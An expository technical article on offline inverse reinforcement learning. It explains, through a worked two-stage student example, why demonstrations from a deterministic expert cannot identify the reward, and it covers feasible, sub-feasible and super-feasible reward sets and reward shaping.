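# Why demonstrations from a deterministic expert cannot identify the reward in offline inverse reinforcement learning

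## What is offline inverse reinforcement learning trying to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward an agent is pursuing from how it behaves. The reward is a number attached to each action the agent might take in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, the agent being observed is called the expert, and is usually a person or program that already does the task well. In the offline version, the learner has only a fixed record of what the expert did. It cannot ask the expert further questions or try things out in the environment.

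Most records of human choice are like this. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the examples of a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst with a file of coupon redemptions, a health economist who wants the trade-off between risk and benefit behind physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer with logs of expert drivers. None of these records has a column for the reward. (Econometricians have worked on much the same problem for decades, under the name dynamic discrete choice.)

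### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choices. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. The transition model $p_h(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The horizon $H$ is the number of stages. The reward $r_h(s,a)$ is the number the agent collects for taking $a$ in $s$ at stage $h$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $\pi_h(s)$ is the action it chooses in state $s$ at stage $h$.

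A student with two stages to get through makes a small enough example to do by hand.

| Stage | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_0$ | study | −1 | $x$ |
| 1 | $s_0$ | rest | +1 | $y$ |
| 2 | $x$ | any | 3 | (end) |
| 2 | $y$ | any | 0 | (end) |

Studying is unpleasant and resting is pleasant. At stage 2 the reward depends only on the student's state, and is 3 in $x$ and 0 in every other state.

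To compare the two actions one has to count what comes later as well as what comes now. Two functions do this. The action value $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent can expect from taking $a$ in $s$ at stage $h$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the same total when the agent follows $\pi$ from the start, this stage included. The Bellman equation ties them together. For a policy that picks one action per state, it reads

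$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^\pi(s'), \qquad V_h^\pi(s) = Q_h^\pi(s,\pi_h(s)), \qquad V_{H+1}^\pi = 0.$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the state it leads to. Since nothing follows the last stage, one starts there and works backwards. For the student, $V_2(x) = 3$ and $V_2(y) = 0$, so

$$Q_1(s_0,\text{study}) = -1 + 3 = 2, \qquad Q_1(s_0,\text{rest}) = 1 + 0 = 1.$$

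An optimal policy has the highest possible expected total reward from the starting state. Here, that policy is to study every time, even though resting has the higher immediate reward.

(Some authors, Kang among them, let the process run for ever and shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The finite version keeps the arithmetic short.)

### Why want the reward and not just the policy?

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave it its standard form, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it both for learning a skill from someone who has it and for the scientific purpose of finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong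 as examples of the scientific use.

Behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on the expert's actions, would be enough if the aim were only to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment. Someone could also write a reward by hand, but Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people are uncomfortable when asked to describe their intent and much more comfortable demonstrating the behaviour they think is right.

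Recovering a reward is useful because it explains why the student studies, which is to reach $x$ despite the effort, and because it predicts what the student will do when circumstances change. If a new rule lets everybody reach $x$, including those who rest, then resting is worth $1 + 3 = 4$ and studying is still worth 2, so the student will rest. If instead studying leads to $x$ only with probability $q$, and otherwise to $y$, then studying is worth $3q - 1$, and the student will give it up once $q$ falls below two thirds. A cloned policy contains only the instruction "study", so it can't be used to predict either change.

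Transfer remains a central aim of inverse reinforcement learning. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as recovering expert rewards that carry over to environments with different dynamics (transition models). Transfer depends on finding the right reward, or at least one that behaves like it in the new environment, because a wrong reward can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly in the old environment and still fail in the new one.

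### What an offline record contains

The formal treatment here follows *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024). Much of the earlier theory assumed an online learner that can visit any state it chooses and ask what the expert would do there. Lazzati and colleagues call that assumption "clearly unrealistic in most practical applications". Their learner has a fixed set of trajectories, each listing the expert's states and actions. They also consider a second dataset from a behavioural policy, which may try actions the expert never takes. Most often, though, the learner has only the expert's trajectories.

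A deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given stage. This is a natural idealisation because every finite MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy. A softmax expert, who takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one, is a different case. The expert's policy must also be optimal for the unknown reward, because otherwise inferring the reward from behaviour would require a model of the expert's mistakes.

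The support of a policy is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the policy reaches with positive probability at each stage. For the student, the states in the support are $s_0$ at stage 1 and $x$ at stage 2. The support includes the pair ($s_0$, study) but not the pair ($s_0$, rest) or the state $y$. The policy and the environment together determine the support, so collecting more data does not enlarge it.

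It helps to separate identification from estimation. Identification concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward, or at least a stated class of equivalent rewards. Estimation concerns how close one can get with finite data. Kang puts identification first, which makes sense because if two rewards lead to exactly the same distribution of data, no estimator can tell them apart, even with unlimited data.

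With a deterministic expert, part of the estimation is easy, because a single visit to a state shows what the expert always does there. The only difficulty is that the expert reaches some states rarely. If it passes through a state in one trajectory out of a hundred, it takes about 300 trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing that state at least once. In the bounds that Lazzati and colleagues prove, the number of expert trajectories needed to find the expert's support and policy depends on how often the expert reaches its least-visited state, and not on the desired accuracy of the final answer.

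Estimating the transition model takes more work. For a learner who may sample any action in any state, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved that the number of samples needed to recover every reward compatible with the expert, to accuracy $\epsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$, grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Sampling everything equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this. So the cost is high but finite, and the error shrinks towards zero as the samples accumulate. One detail of their method shows what changes offline. Where the learner has no samples yet for a state and action, the estimated transition model puts equal probability on every next state. For their learner this is a placeholder, soon overwritten. For a learner with only the expert's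 record, the placeholder for an action the expert never takes would stay there for good.

In the student's case, the thousandth trajectory makes us slightly more confident that studying always leads to $x$, but it provides no information about where resting leads.

### From one reward to a set of rewards

Ng and Russell observed that optimal behaviour is compatible with many rewards, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. They proposed heuristics that prefer a reward separating the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Later work proposed other rules, of which maximum margin and maximum entropy are probably the best known. Each rule selects one reward from among those that fit the demonstrations equally well.

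Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, made the whole collection of compatible rewards the object of study. The feasible set is the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal in the true environment. In symbols, and in the version that Lazzati and colleagues use,

$$\mathcal{R}_{p,\pi^E} = \Big\{\, r \;:\; J(\pi^E; p, r) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi; p, r) \,\Big\},$$

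where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy, $p$ the transition model, and $J$ the expected total reward from the starting state.

Researchers began estimating the whole feasible set, rather than a single reward, because they wanted to know how errors in the estimated policy and transition model affect the recovered reward. When an algorithm picks one reward, the answer depends on its selection rule. Earlier theoretical guarantees also often assumed that the reward was unique, which it generally is not. The feasible set depends only on the environment and the expert. It contains the expert's true reward, so a statement that holds for every member holds for the true one. An algorithm that returns a single reward can then be described as a rule for choosing a member of the set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, say that many theoretical works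 on the online problem now estimate the entire set because of the identifiability problem.

Someone who needs a single reward to train a machine will still have to choose one from the set, because describing the set does not remove the ambiguity.

The 2021 definition required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never enters. Lazzati and colleagues dropped that requirement for the offline problem. The expert never enters $y$, so what it would do there does not appear in the data and does not affect the total reward from the starting state. Under their definition, the expert's action must be at least as good as every alternative in the states the expert does reach, whatever the agent would go on to do elsewhere. The feasible set then does not depend on the expert's behaviour outside the support, but it still depends on the transition model there, because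 the value of an alternative action depends on where it leads. They therefore bracket the feasible set between a smaller and a larger set, the sub- and super-feasible sets, which offline data can determine.

For the student one can write the feasible set down. Consider only candidate rewards which, like the true one, depend at stage 2 on the state alone. Such a reward is feasible exactly when

$$r_1(s_0,\text{study}) + r_2(x) \;\geq\; r_1(s_0,\text{rest}) + r_2(y).$$

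The true reward satisfies the inequality, with 2 on the left and 1 on the right. So does a reward that gives 0 for studying, −1 for resting and 0 for both $x$ and $y$, which describes a student who dislikes resting and does not care about $x$. Both students study in the original environment. Under the new rule that lets everybody reach $x$, the true student rests, while the student with the second reward still studies. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the fact that a demonstration can show that the expert's action is optimal but not how much worse the other actions are.

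That inequality also relies on a fact from the table that is missing from the record, namely that resting leads to $y$. In every recorded trajectory, the student starts in $s_0$, studies, and arrives in $x$. Suppose a learner has unlimited copies of this trajectory and knows that the student is optimising something. Can the learner determine the student's reward from these data?

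## Would the reward be identified if the policy and the environment were fully known?

The reward would still not be identified, because many different rewards make the same policy optimal in the same environment. The learner couldn't work out the reward even if it knew everything the student's record leaves out, namely that resting leads to $y$ and what the student would do in every state, including $y$.

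*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this ambiguity to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing optimal control policies. According to the paper, ordinary optimal behaviour shows only that the observed actions maximise the action value, and other actions may do equally well. We assume for now that the learner knows the transition model exactly for every action, to separate this ambiguity from the problem that offline data add.

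### The condition for a policy to be optimal

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given deterministic policy optimal. Suppose the process runs forever, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of each next state when the expert acts, and let $P_a$ be the same matrix when the agent takes action $a$ in every state. The value $V$ of following the expert satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

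In any state the agent collects $R(s)$ whatever it does, so the actions differ only in where they lead. The expert's action is therefore best when no alternative leads, on average, to a more valuable next state, which means $P_\pi V \geq P_a V$ in every row. (Checking one change of action at a time is enough, because a policy that no single change can improve is optimal.) Substituting for $V$ gives the condition in the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use:

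$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a.$$

A two-state example shows how little can be learned about the reward even when the policy and the environment are fully known. In each state, left or right, the agent can stay or cross to the other. The expert stays in the left state and crosses from right to left. Then $V(\text{left}) = R(\text{left})/(1-\gamma)$ and $V(\text{right}) = R(\text{right}) + \gamma R(\text{left})/(1-\gamma)$. The expert's policy is optimal if $V(\text{left}) \geq V(\text{right})$, which simplifies to $R(\text{left}) \geq R(\text{right})$. Knowing what the expert does in every state therefore shows only that the reward in the left state is at least as large as the reward in the right state.

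Like the student's condition, the general condition consists only of inequalities, one for each untaken action in each state, with no equation to fix any magnitude. The student's single inequality relates four numbers, the rewards for studying, resting, $x$ and $y$. It cuts the space of possible rewards exactly in half, so a learner who knows everything about the policy and the environment learns only which half contains the true reward.

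### Constants and units

Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies every inequality with equality. Cao and colleagues give another degenerate example, a reward that is positive for the expert's action in each state and zero for all other actions. The positive value should be the same in every state, since otherwise an action that leads to a state with a larger reward could be better than the expert's. This reward makes any deterministic expert's policy optimal, but it contains no information beyond that policy.

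Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal either, and nor does adding a constant, because every policy gains the same total. In the student's case one can subtract 3 from both of the stage 2 rewards, so that $x$ is worth 0 and $y$ is worth −3. A student who wanted $x$ has turned into one who dreads $y$, and no change to the transition model would ever make the two behave differently. (It would be another matter if some actions ended the process early, since an agent could then collect more of a positive constant by keeping the process going.)

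### Potential shaping

A less obvious change moves reward from one period to another. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that cares about the long run is indifferent to raising the reward in this period and lowering it in the next.

To do this systematically, choose any function $\Phi_h(s)$ of the state and stage, called a potential, with $\Phi_{H+1} = 0$. The shaped reward is

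$$r'_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \Phi_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi_{h+1}(s').$$

(Many authors reverse the signs of the two potential terms, which makes no difference because $\Phi$ is arbitrary. With discounting, $\gamma$ multiplies the sum.)

The proof that optimal policies survive is short. Follow any policy through the stages and add up the extra reward. On average, the total is

$$\big(\Phi_1(s_1) - \Phi_2(s_2)\big) + \big(\Phi_2(s_2) - \Phi_3(s_3)\big) + \dots + \Phi_H(s_H) = \Phi_1(s_1).$$

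All the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy gains the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Starting the sum at a later stage $h$ gives $Q'_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) + \Phi_h(s)$ and $V'_h(s) = V_h(s) + \Phi_h(s)$, so the difference in value between two actions in the same state doesn't change either.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had a practical reason to study this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Engineers often add rewards during training to guide a learning agent towards its goal, and some of these additions had caused well-known bugs. The paper traces the bugs to bonuses that don't come from a potential. It also proves that any change other than potential-based shaping and positive rescaling may lead to suboptimal policies, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

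The converse concerns reward changes that preserve optimal policies in every environment, so it does not imply that a known policy determines the reward up to shaping and rescaling. Here the environment is fixed and known, and Cao and colleagues point out that shaping then does not produce all the rewards that fit the policy. Shaping preserves the differences in value between actions exactly, whereas optimality only requires that the expert's action be no worse than the others.

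### All the freedom at once

Metelli and colleagues use a formula that covers both kinds of freedom. Leaving aside limits on the size of the reward, $r$ makes the expert's policy optimal in every state exactly when one can write it as

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') - G_h(s,a).$$

Here $V$ can be any function of state and stage that is zero after the last stage. The gap $G_h(s,a)$ is zero for the expert's action and can be any non-negative number for every other action. Every such choice of $V$ and $G$ gives a feasible reward. The terms in $V$ are a shaped version of the zero reward, and $G$ is what the agent loses by deviating from the expert's action.

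For the student, the recipe replaces the four rewards with four free numbers: the values of $s_0$, $x$ and $y$, and the gap for resting, which must not be negative. Here are two very different students built this way, next to the true one.

| | Study | Rest | $x$ | $y$ | Value of studying | Value of resting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True student | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Enjoys studying | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
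| Obsessed with $x$ | −1 | 1 | 300 | 0 | 299 | 1 | 298 |

The second student's reward is a shaped version of the true one, with a potential of −3 in state $x$ and zero elsewhere. This student likes the work and doesn't care where it leads. The third student feels the same as the true student about studying and resting but values $x$ a hundred times as much. Shaping can't produce that reward from the true one, because shaping doesn't change the gap, and here the gap has grown from 1 to 298.

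All three students study in the original environment, but their choices can differ if studying leads to $x$ only with probability $q$. The true student stops studying when $q$ is below two thirds, as before, and the obsessed student stops only when it is below 1 in 150. The student who enjoys studying never stops. If everybody reaches $x$ whether or not they study, the true student and the obsessed student rest, while the one who enjoys studying still studies.

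The shaped reward fails this last test because its value for resting depends on the old transition model. It uses the potential of $y$, where resting used to lead. Shaping is supposed to be safe in every environment, and it would have been safe here if the reward had depended on where the student actually lands. Resting and landing in $x$ would then have given a reward of $1 + 3 = 4$, and this student would have rested too. But nobody ever landed in $x$ by resting in the old environment, so the old policy could not determine that reward.

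### Counting policies

A counting argument leads to the same conclusion without any inequalities. Take a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, and an expert whose policy is stationary, meaning that it is the same at every stage. A deterministic policy picks one of 4 actions in each of 10 states, so there are

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576 = 2^{20}$$

policies. It takes 20 bits to name one of them, so someone who knows the expert's policy completely has at most 20 bits of information about the reward.

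The reward is a list of 40 real numbers, one for each state-action pair. Even if each number could take only 256 values, there would be $2^{320}$ possible rewards, or about $2^{300}$ per policy on average. With real numbers, there is a continuum of rewards for each policy. More demonstrations don't help, because once the learner has the whole policy, they only repeat the same 20 bits. In the student's problem, only the first choice matters, so the policy carries a single bit, which is why the inequality ruled out half of the possible rewards.

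The argument is crude because it doesn't show which rewards share a policy, and it doesn't apply to every problem. If the learner already knows that the reward is 1 in a single goal state and 0 elsewhere, there are only 10 candidates, and 20 bits might be more than enough to tell them apart. The limit also disappears when the expert's choices are real numbers, such as a softmax expert's action probabilities or a continuous action like a steering angle.

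### Which ambiguities matter?

Some of this freedom looks harmless, such as the choice of units for the student's reward. Amin and Singh call the harmless part representational unidentifiability. It is the failure to distinguish behaviourally equivalent rewards, which lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition model and discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when one can be turned into the other by positive rescaling and adding a constant. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states are therefore equivalent. A convention, such as setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, can remove this ambiguity.

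Amin and Singh also count the constant reward as representational, although it is not equivalent to the others. Any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, including that of an agent whose reward is not constant. An algorithm that always recognised the constant reward would therefore misjudge some agents with non-constant rewards, so they require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

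The remaining problem is experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one where the learner watched. Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x is rewarding, or perhaps another square is rewarding too, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. The observed policy fits both explanations, and only a maze with different walls could distinguish them. The three students are also an example of experimental unidentifiability.

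Amin and Singh call the representational part superficial, which seems right if one only wants to predict what this agent will do. The unit of reward would matter if someone wanted to add one person's reward to another's.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a kind of data as good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that purpose. The paper then works out exactly which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, for many kinds of data.

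For optimal policies, they find much the same freedom as in the formula above, with free values and gaps, but they assume an expert who takes every optimal action some of the time. If such an expert never takes an action, that action must be strictly worse, which rules out the constant reward. A deterministic expert also leaves out actions that are exactly as good as the chosen one, so the learner can never rule out a tie. A softmax expert reveals more. If the temperature is known and the reward depends only on the state and action, the reward is identified up to potential shaping.

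This ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, because the expert's policy is optimal under every candidate reward. Behavioural cloning would be enough for that goal anyway.

The choice of reward matters for predicting how much reward a mistake would lose, or how often a less careful student would make one. A softmax student with a temperature of 1 studies 73% of the time under the true reward and almost always under the obsessed student's reward. Under the reward of the student who enjoys studying, the figure is also 73%, because shaping does not change the gaps between action values. Shaping is therefore harmless here, but the expert's policy also leaves the size of the gaps undetermined, which does affect these predictions.

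Transfer to a new environment is the hardest case. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the fact that rewards in the feasible set may lead to different policies in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger result that, when rewards can depend on the next state, the learned reward is unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities have changed. For example, suppose studying leads to $x$ and $y$ equally often, and the reward includes a bonus of $k$ for landing in $x$ and a penalty of $k$ for landing in $y$. The two average out to zero, so they don't affect the value of studying, and no policy in this environment can reveal $k$. If studying leads to $x$ three times out of four in the new environment, the average becomes $k/2$, which could be any number. The proof doesn't apply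 to rewards $r_h(s,a)$, which depend only on the state and action, but the example of the students shows that transfer can fail for those too.

Skalse and colleagues also consider a learner who sees only the trajectories of an optimal policy, and so doesn't know what the expert would do in states it never visits. The rewards in those states can take almost any values, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the expert's path. Checking this requires knowing where each untried action leads, which the trajectories don't show.

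## What exactly does the negative result prove?

The learner cannot determine the student's reward, even with unlimited copies of the trajectory. It can't even tell which rewards are compatible with the student's behaviour, because that depends on where resting leads, and the student never rests. The negative result of Lazzati and colleagues describes the rewards that such a learner can still be certain about.

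### Environments that fit the record equally well

To see why more data do not help, consider the probability of recording a particular trajectory $s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots, s_H, a_H$. It is

$$\mu(s_1)\;\pi^E_1(a_1 \mid s_1)\;p_1(s_2 \mid s_1,a_1)\;\pi^E_2(a_2 \mid s_2)\;\cdots\;\pi^E_H(a_H \mid s_H),$$

where $\mu(s_1)$ is the probability of starting in $s_1$, and $\pi^E_h(a \mid s)$ is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. If a trajectory contains an action the expert never takes, one of the factors is zero, and so is the product. It makes no difference what transition probability comes next to that zero. One can therefore change where the untried actions lead without changing the probability of any trajectory.

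A transition model is consistent if it agrees with the true one on every state-action pair in the expert's support, and $[p]$ is the set of all consistent models. They all generate the same data, so no amount of data can favour one over another. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state at a given stage. With 10 states and 4 actions, it therefore tries at most 10 of the 40 state-action pairs at each stage, and the data don't determine the transitions for the rest.

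In every consistent model of the student's problem, studying leads to $x$. Resting leads to $x$ with some probability $u$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and otherwise to $y$ or back to $s_0$. In the true environment $u$ is 0. Under the true reward, studying is worth 2 and resting is worth $1 + 3u$, so studying is optimal only if $u$ is at most one third. At $u = 1$ the student would rest, because resting is worth 4, as it was under the rule that let everybody reach $x$. So whether the true reward explains the student's behaviour depends on $u$, and the record contains no information about $u$.

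### The sub- and super-feasible sets

Each consistent model has its own feasible set, and the learner doesn't know which one is right. Lazzati and colleagues take the intersection and the union of all of them:

$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p' \in [p]} \mathcal{R}_{p',\pi^E}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p' \in [p]} \mathcal{R}_{p',\pi^E}.$$

The intersection is the sub-feasible set. It contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in every consistent model, so the learner can be certain that they are compatible with the expert's behaviour. I.e., the data certify them. The union is the super-feasible set, whose members make the expert optimal in at least one consistent model. The data exclude any reward outside it. Since the true transition model is itself consistent, the feasible set lies between the two:

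$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{p,\pi^E} \subseteq \mathcal{R}^{\cup}.$$

If a reward is in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible set, the demonstrations don't determine whether it is compatible with the expert's behaviour, because that depends on where the untried actions lead.

Infinitely many models are consistent with the data, but two are enough to classify a given reward. Both are built backwards from the last stage. In the first, every untried action leads to the most valuable next state, which makes the alternatives to the expert's action as good as possible. If the expert is still optimal in this model, it is optimal in all of them, and the reward is certified. In the second, every untried action leads to the least valuable next state. If the expert is not optimal in this model, the data exclude the reward.

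For the student, consider again only rewards that depend on the state alone at stage 2. A reward is certified when

$$r_1(s_0,\text{study}) + r_2(x) \;\geq\; r_1(s_0,\text{rest}) + \max_{s} r_2(s),$$

and the data exclude it when the inequality fails even with $\min_s r_2(s)$ in place of the maximum. The inequality for the feasible set had $r_2(y)$ in that position.

### Why not learn the feasible set itself?

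One might hope that some cleverer method could find the feasible set exactly. Theorem C.1 of Lazzati and colleagues rules this out.

The theorem uses a standard notion of learnability called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A quantity is learnable if there is an algorithm which, for any error $\epsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, gets within $\epsilon$ of it with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a finite number of samples. To measure errors one needs a distance $d$ between sets of rewards. The theorem allows any distance that is positive whenever two sets differ and that satisfies

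$$d(A,B) \leq \rho\,\big(d(A,C) + d(C,B)\big)$$

for some finite number $\rho$. (The ordinary triangle inequality is the case $\rho = 1$.)

The theorem's assumptions favor the learner, who already knows the expert's support and what the expert would do in every state, and lacks only the transition model. If the policy that collected the data leaves even one state-action pair untried, the older version of the feasible set, which requires the expert to be optimal in every state, is not learnable. If, in addition, some policy can reach a state that the data don't cover, the newer version isn't learnable either.

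The proof constructs two environments that produce the same data but have different feasible sets. In the student's case, resting leads to $y$ in environment A and to $x$ in environment B. The true reward is feasible in A but not in B, so the two feasible sets are some distance $c > 0$ apart. An algorithm that could learn the feasible set would be able to achieve an error below $c/(2\rho)$ with a failure probability below one half in either environment. No answer can be that close to both sets, because the inequality above would then put them less than $c$ apart. The algorithm would therefore have to give an answer close to A's set more than half the time in A, and one close to B's set more than half the time in B. But it receives the same data in both environments, so it gives any particular answer with the same probability in both. Two mutually exclusive outcomes would then each have a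 probability above one half, which is impossible.

The same argument works for other problems. We change where a single untried action leads and find a reward for which the change matters.

The second condition excludes gaps in the data that are harmless. Suppose the data cover everything except one state at stage 1, and the process never starts in that state. Nothing that could happen there affects the expert's total reward, so the sub-feasible set, the feasible set and the super-feasible set are all equal. The condition holds in the student's problem because a student who rested would reach $y$.

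The condition is slightly stronger than necessary. The proof needs only an untried action in a state visited in the data before the last stage. If resting really led to $x$, no policy would reach an unvisited state at stage 2, so the theorem as stated would not apply. Even then, the learner could not distinguish environments A and B.

Given that the feasible set is out of reach, how close can one get? Theorem C.2 states that the sub-feasible set is the largest learnable set that is guaranteed to lie inside the feasible set, and the super-feasible set is the smallest learnable set that is guaranteed to contain it. Both are learnable because they depend only on the expert's support, its actions there and where those actions lead, all of which the trajectories reveal. (The algorithm IRLO, from the same paper, estimates both sets from a finite number of trajectories.)

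The sub-feasible set is the largest set of rewards that a method can certify without risking error. If a method also certifies a reward $\bar r$ outside this set, then by definition there is some consistent model $p'$ in which $\bar r$ does not make the expert optimal. If $p'$ were the true environment, the data would look the same, so the method would wrongly certify $\bar r$ there too. Likewise, a method that excludes a reward in the super-feasible set would wrongly exclude it in a consistent environment where that reward is compatible with the expert's behaviour.

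So "tightest" means tightest among methods that must be right in every consistent environment. Someone willing to assume that resting probably doesn't lead to $x$ could conclude more, but that would be an assumption about the environment, not something learned from the student.

### The immediate reward of an untried action

Proposition 8.1 describes what is in the sub-feasible set when the learner has only the expert's trajectories. Suppose there are at least two actions and the expert is deterministic. Then every certified reward satisfies

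$$r_h(s,\pi^E_h(s)) \;\geq\; r_h(s,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every state $s$ that the expert reaches at stage $h$. In words, a certified reward never gives an untried action a higher immediate reward than the expert's action.

The proof uses an equivalent condition for feasibility. Let $V^*_h(s)$ be the value of state $s$ at stage $h$ under an optimal policy, and let $Q^*_h(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ there and behaving optimally afterwards. A policy's total reward falls short of the best possible total by a sum over stages and states. Each term is the probability that the policy visits $s$ at stage $h$, multiplied by $V^*_h(s) - Q^*_h(s,a)$, where $a$ is the action it takes there. No term is negative, so a policy is optimal exactly when every term is zero. A reward is therefore feasible exactly when the expert's action has the highest $Q^*$ in every state the expert reaches.

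Now take any certified reward $r$ and any state $s$ that the expert reaches at stage $h$. Write $a^E$ for the expert's action there and let $a$ be some other action. Since $r$ is feasible in every consistent model $p'$, we have $Q^*_h(s,a) \leq Q^*_h(s,a^E)$ in every such model. Splitting each side into the immediate reward and what follows, and rearranging, gives

$$r_h(s,a) \;\leq\; r_h(s,a^E) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a^E)\,V^*_{h+1}(s') - \sum_{s'} p'_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*_{h+1}(s').$$

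The first sum uses the true probabilities $p_h$, because every consistent model has the true transition probabilities for the expert's action. The second sum uses $p'_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$, which can be any distribution, because the expert never takes $a$ in $s$ at stage $h$.

Since the inequality has to hold for every choice, it has to hold for the least favourable one, in which $a$ always leads to the most valuable next state. This choice doesn't affect $V^*_{h+1}$, which depends only on what happens from stage $h+1$ onwards. The inequality becomes

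$$r_h(s,a) \;\leq\; r_h(s,a^E) + \Big[\sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a^E)\,V^*_{h+1}(s') - \max_{s'} V^*_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

The bracket is an average minus a maximum, so it is zero or negative. Hence $r_h(s,a) \leq r_h(s,a^E)$, which is what the proposition states.

An obvious objection is that the proof relies on a far-fetched environment. Untried actions don't usually lead straight to the best state there is, and a sensible learner would discount that possibility. But the proposition survives with a much more modest one. Suppose the learner merely can't rule out that $a$ leads to the same next states as $a^E$, with the same probabilities. In that model the two sums in the first inequality are equal and cancel, and again $r_h(s,a) \leq r_h(s,a^E)$. So for the result to hold, it is enough that the untried action might have the same consequences as the expert's. (This shorter argument also works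 when the process runs for ever.)

The requirement is stronger if the untried action is allowed to lead to the best next state, because the bracketed term can then be well below zero. Suppose studying leads to $x$ with probability 3/4 and otherwise to $y$, and that $x$ is worth 3 and every other state is worth 0. The average is then 2.25 and the maximum is 3, so a reward with these values is certified only if resting is at least 0.75 less pleasant than studying.

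The proposition's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. For example, a reward of 0 for studying, −1 for resting, 0 in $x$ and 10 in $y$ meets the condition, since resting has a lower reward than studying. But this reward isn't certified, because resting might lead to $y$, and in fact it does.

### Which students does the record certify?

The following table applies both tests to six possible students, including the three from the comparison of feasible rewards. "Elsewhere" means $y$ or $s_0$ at stage 2. The value of resting is a range because it depends on where resting leads.

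| | Study | Rest | $x$ | Elsewhere | Value of studying | Value of resting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True student | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 4 | undecided |
| Obsessed with $x$ | −1 | 1 | 300 | 0 | 299 | 1 to 301 | undecided |
| Enjoys studying | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | certified |
| Dislikes resting | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | certified |
| Opposite of the true student | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 to −1 | undecided |
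| Loves resting | −1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 to 8 | excluded |

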